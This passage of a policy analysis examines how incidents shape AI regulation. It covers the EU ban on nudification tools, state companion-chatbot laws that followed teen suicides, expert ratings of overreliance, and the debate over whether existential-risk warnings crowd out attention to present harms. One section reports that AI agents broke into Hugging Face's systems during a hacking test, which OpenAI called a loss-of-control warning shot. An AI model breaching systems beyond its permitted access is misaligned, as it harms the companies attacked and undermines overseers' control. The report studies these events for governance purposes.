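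EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, criticises the use of this bill, arguing that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process when the annual review existed for this purpose. The same amendments postponed the AI Act's main duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027. This delay was a central aim of the original proposal and did not result from the scandal, but the ban gave politicians a popular measure to cite. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, one of the lead negotiators mentions the extended deadlines and the ban together as achievements of the law.

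The ban has had little visible effect so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites for making such images were still available on the day it took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Enforcement also depends on national authorities. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement system.

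### Emotional reliance on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months chatting with a bot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October, and other families have brought similar cases. A suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed, and settlements leave the question unresolved.

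Overreliance had been on risk lists for years, and by 2024 about a quarter of the Repository's frameworks mentioned it. Laws came later. According to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026), legislators in 27 US states were considering 78 chatbot bills six weeks into the 2026 session. By the middle of the year, at least 11 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows. They include:

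- New York: The first such law took effect on 5 November 2025. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.
- California: SB 243, in effect since January 2026, was the first to include protections specifically for minors. It also lets injured people sue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.
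- Connecticut: Since October 2026, operators have had to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and have a plan for responding, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026).
- Washington: From January 2027, the state will restrict chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or pressing them to spend money to keep the relationship going, as IAPP's *A view from DC* describes.

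Visible victims explain these laws better than political timing does. No single bill happened to be open, and states as politically different as Idaho and California acted within about a year of each other. The deaths also seem to have influenced which parts of the problem legislators addressed. The Repository's category covers adults who become emotionally dependent and people who trust AI in a medical emergency, but the laws concentrate on children and suicide.

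It probably also helped that remedies were available. Crisis lines existed long before chatbots, so legislators could require operators to refer suicidal users to one. Several states also require operators to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine, in some cases every hour for minors. It would be much harder to write a rule against an adult gradually coming to prefer a chatbot to friends.

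### Why experts worry about overreliance but rate it low

The Delphi experts ranked overreliance eighth among their top concerns but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that either the risk's prominence or a gap in the severity scale could explain the difference.

Prominence may matter. Only 111 of the 272 experts rated the severity of overreliance, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. The survey ran from September to November 2025, when the deaths and the first state laws were in the news. If prominence caused the gap, the other 161 experts should have chosen overreliance more often than the 111 who knew the subject. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

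The severity scale's ten areas of harm include physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but not mental health or damage to relationships. An expert could count a suicide as a death, but had no obvious place to record a million people becoming lonelier. The scale also gives most weight to catastrophes, though someone might reasonably worry more about a harm that is already happening than about a greater harm that is unlikely within five years.

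The gap suggests that even specialists can prioritize risks differently by concern than by severity. It doesn't show that legislators overreacted to the deaths, because a law that prevents a few suicides at little cost may be worthwhile even if 19 other AI risks are more severe. But if prominence affects specialists, it probably affects legislators at least as much.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

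The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework all listed loss of control before it caused a famous incident, so a visible victim can't be the reason they included it.

The incident led to action under existing arrangements. OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Earlier risk lists may help the state, because a company will find it harder to call a danger unforeseeable after describing it in its own framework.

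As of early December, no new federal law had followed. Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, but their timing alone does not show that the break-in prompted them. An alarming incident may also not meet a legal threshold. For example, a break-in that hurts nobody and does limited damage would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

It is too early to say whether victims, remedies or timing will matter most in this case. The immediate victim was a company rather than a child or a woman whose picture had been altered, which may make the incident less compelling to the public. But officials do not have to invent a category for it, because the earlier lists already include one.

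### Inequality and environmental harm

Few federal documents mention environmental harm or inequality, although the Delphi experts considered both serious dangers. Neither has caused a scandal like the one over Grok. A data centre's electricity use rises month by month, and a company that hires fewer junior staff may not say whether AI was the reason.

One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study expected large models and their infrastructure to keep consuming energy and straining resources. Another wrote that inequality was already deeply entrenched and that AI might worsen it by automating some jobs while enriching the owners of AI systems. Both were describing trends, so a politician who wanted to respond would have no obvious date on which to call for action and no identifiable person to name a law after.

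A lack of public interest is probably not the main reason some AI harms are neglected. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and argue that concern rises when messages address nearby harms, such as job disruption and damage to relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. The lead authors work for an advocacy organisation, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Still, their results suggest that people can care about a gradual harm when they see how it might affect them.

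Both harms appear in a larger share of the Repository's frameworks now than in the 2024 version, even without a dramatic event. Adding a line to a taxonomy takes little effort, whereas passing a law requires persuading a majority and often overcoming opposition from people who would have to pay. A striking incident may therefore be more useful to legislators than to researchers.

These comparisons can't show how much the absence of an incident matters. Environmental rules would cost data-centre owners money, and many politicians want data centres built in their area, so such rules might be rare even after a disaster. The three incidents are also a biased sample, because they are famous partly for their consequences. A better test would take all AI incidents with similar amounts of press coverage, including those that led to nothing, and check which were followed by new rules within two years.

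### The crowding-out argument

Incidents and dramatic warnings that direct attention towards some harms might also draw it away from others. Critics usually make this crowding-out argument about extinction and other existential risks. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that talk of distant dangers benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their current products do.

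The argument does not require existential risk to be imaginary. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Governments, newspapers and funders can deal with only a limited number of AI problems at once.
2. Warnings about existential risk take up some of that capacity.
3. Without those warnings, much of the capacity would go to present harms such as discrimination.
4. Present harms lose more in this way than they gain from the extra interest in AI.

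Few people would dispute the first step, and the second is plausible because so many summits and company frameworks have concentrated on extreme risks. The third and fourth steps are harder to establish. An official who tests models for weapons risks might otherwise have worked on discrimination or, just as easily, on nuclear power. Work on one harm can also help with another. For instance, a law that requires companies to report serious incidents may reveal discrimination as well as loss of control.

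*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes premise by premise through a version of the argument that debate over existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms, and finds it largely unsupported. It cites evidence that attention to immediate harms has not fallen during the debate, and in some cases has grown. This evidence does not rule out a distracting effect, because attention might have grown even faster without the debate.

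Recent laws and policies give mixed evidence on whether attention to extreme AI harms crowds out attention to everyday ones. In the autumn of 2025, California enacted SB 53 on catastrophic risks and SB 243 on companion chatbots within about a month of each other, and its civil rights rules on automated hiring decisions also took effect. This suggests that one legislature could address both kinds of harm in the same session. By contrast, when the British government tightened its AI Security Institute's focus on security, it said the institute would not focus on bias. The EU's draft Code also made discrimination an optional risk to consider for a time, because its drafters wanted to concentrate on risks from the most advanced capabilities. The British and EU cases look more like crowding out, although political changes and pressure from companies may have contributed.

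### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best-known test of the argument. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

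Hoes and Gilardi had participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

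The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, and values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
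| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's concern about existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

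One result fits the crowding-out argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third study did not reproduce the drop. Its reported effect and unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the second study's looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which does not rule it out.

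The design also limits what we can learn about news coverage from the experiments. The control group read nothing, so the comparison in the table shows the effect of reading about existential risk in addition to one's usual news. It doesn't show what happens when a newspaper has room for only one AI story and existential risk displaces another topic. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of coverage, and the participants answered immediately, so we don't know how long the effects lasted.

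### Why worry differs from laws and budgets

A person can become more worried about extinction and biased hiring at the same time, and Hoes and Gilardi's scales didn't require anyone to lower one rating to raise another. But a legislative committee has to decide which bill gets this week's hearing, and an agency can't assign the same employee full-time to two jobs. Crowding out could therefore happen in government even if every voter continued to care about every harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

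Whether present harms lose out depends partly on whether the total budget grows. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on AI risks, with 20% for extreme risks and $80 million for everything else. If public alarm raises the extreme share to 50% and the budget to $180 million, the other harms receive $90 million. Their share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but they have $10 million more. If the budget stays at $100 million, they lose $30 million. In general, if B is the budget and s is the share for extreme risks, the other harms gain only when

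new B × (1 − new s) > old B × (1 − old s)

Both sides of the debate can therefore cite accurate figures from the same agency, one using shares and the other dollar amounts. More funding may also not produce many more evaluations if only a few specialists can evaluate AI models. It may raise their salaries instead, at least until universities train more people.

The experiments suggest that warnings about extinction have not made people indifferent to discrimination. This matters because legislators respond to voters and would have less reason to spend time on discrimination if the public stopped caring about it. But officials also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and deadlines, none of which the experiments included.

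In a closer test, legislative staff would read different briefings and then divide a fixed number of hearing days among several AI risks. If staff who read about extinction gave fewer days to discrimination than staff who read an unrelated briefing, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. Researchers could also track how agencies divide staff time and spending among types of harm before and after an event such as the July break-in. They would need to record new money separately from transfers, since only transfers take resources away from existing work.
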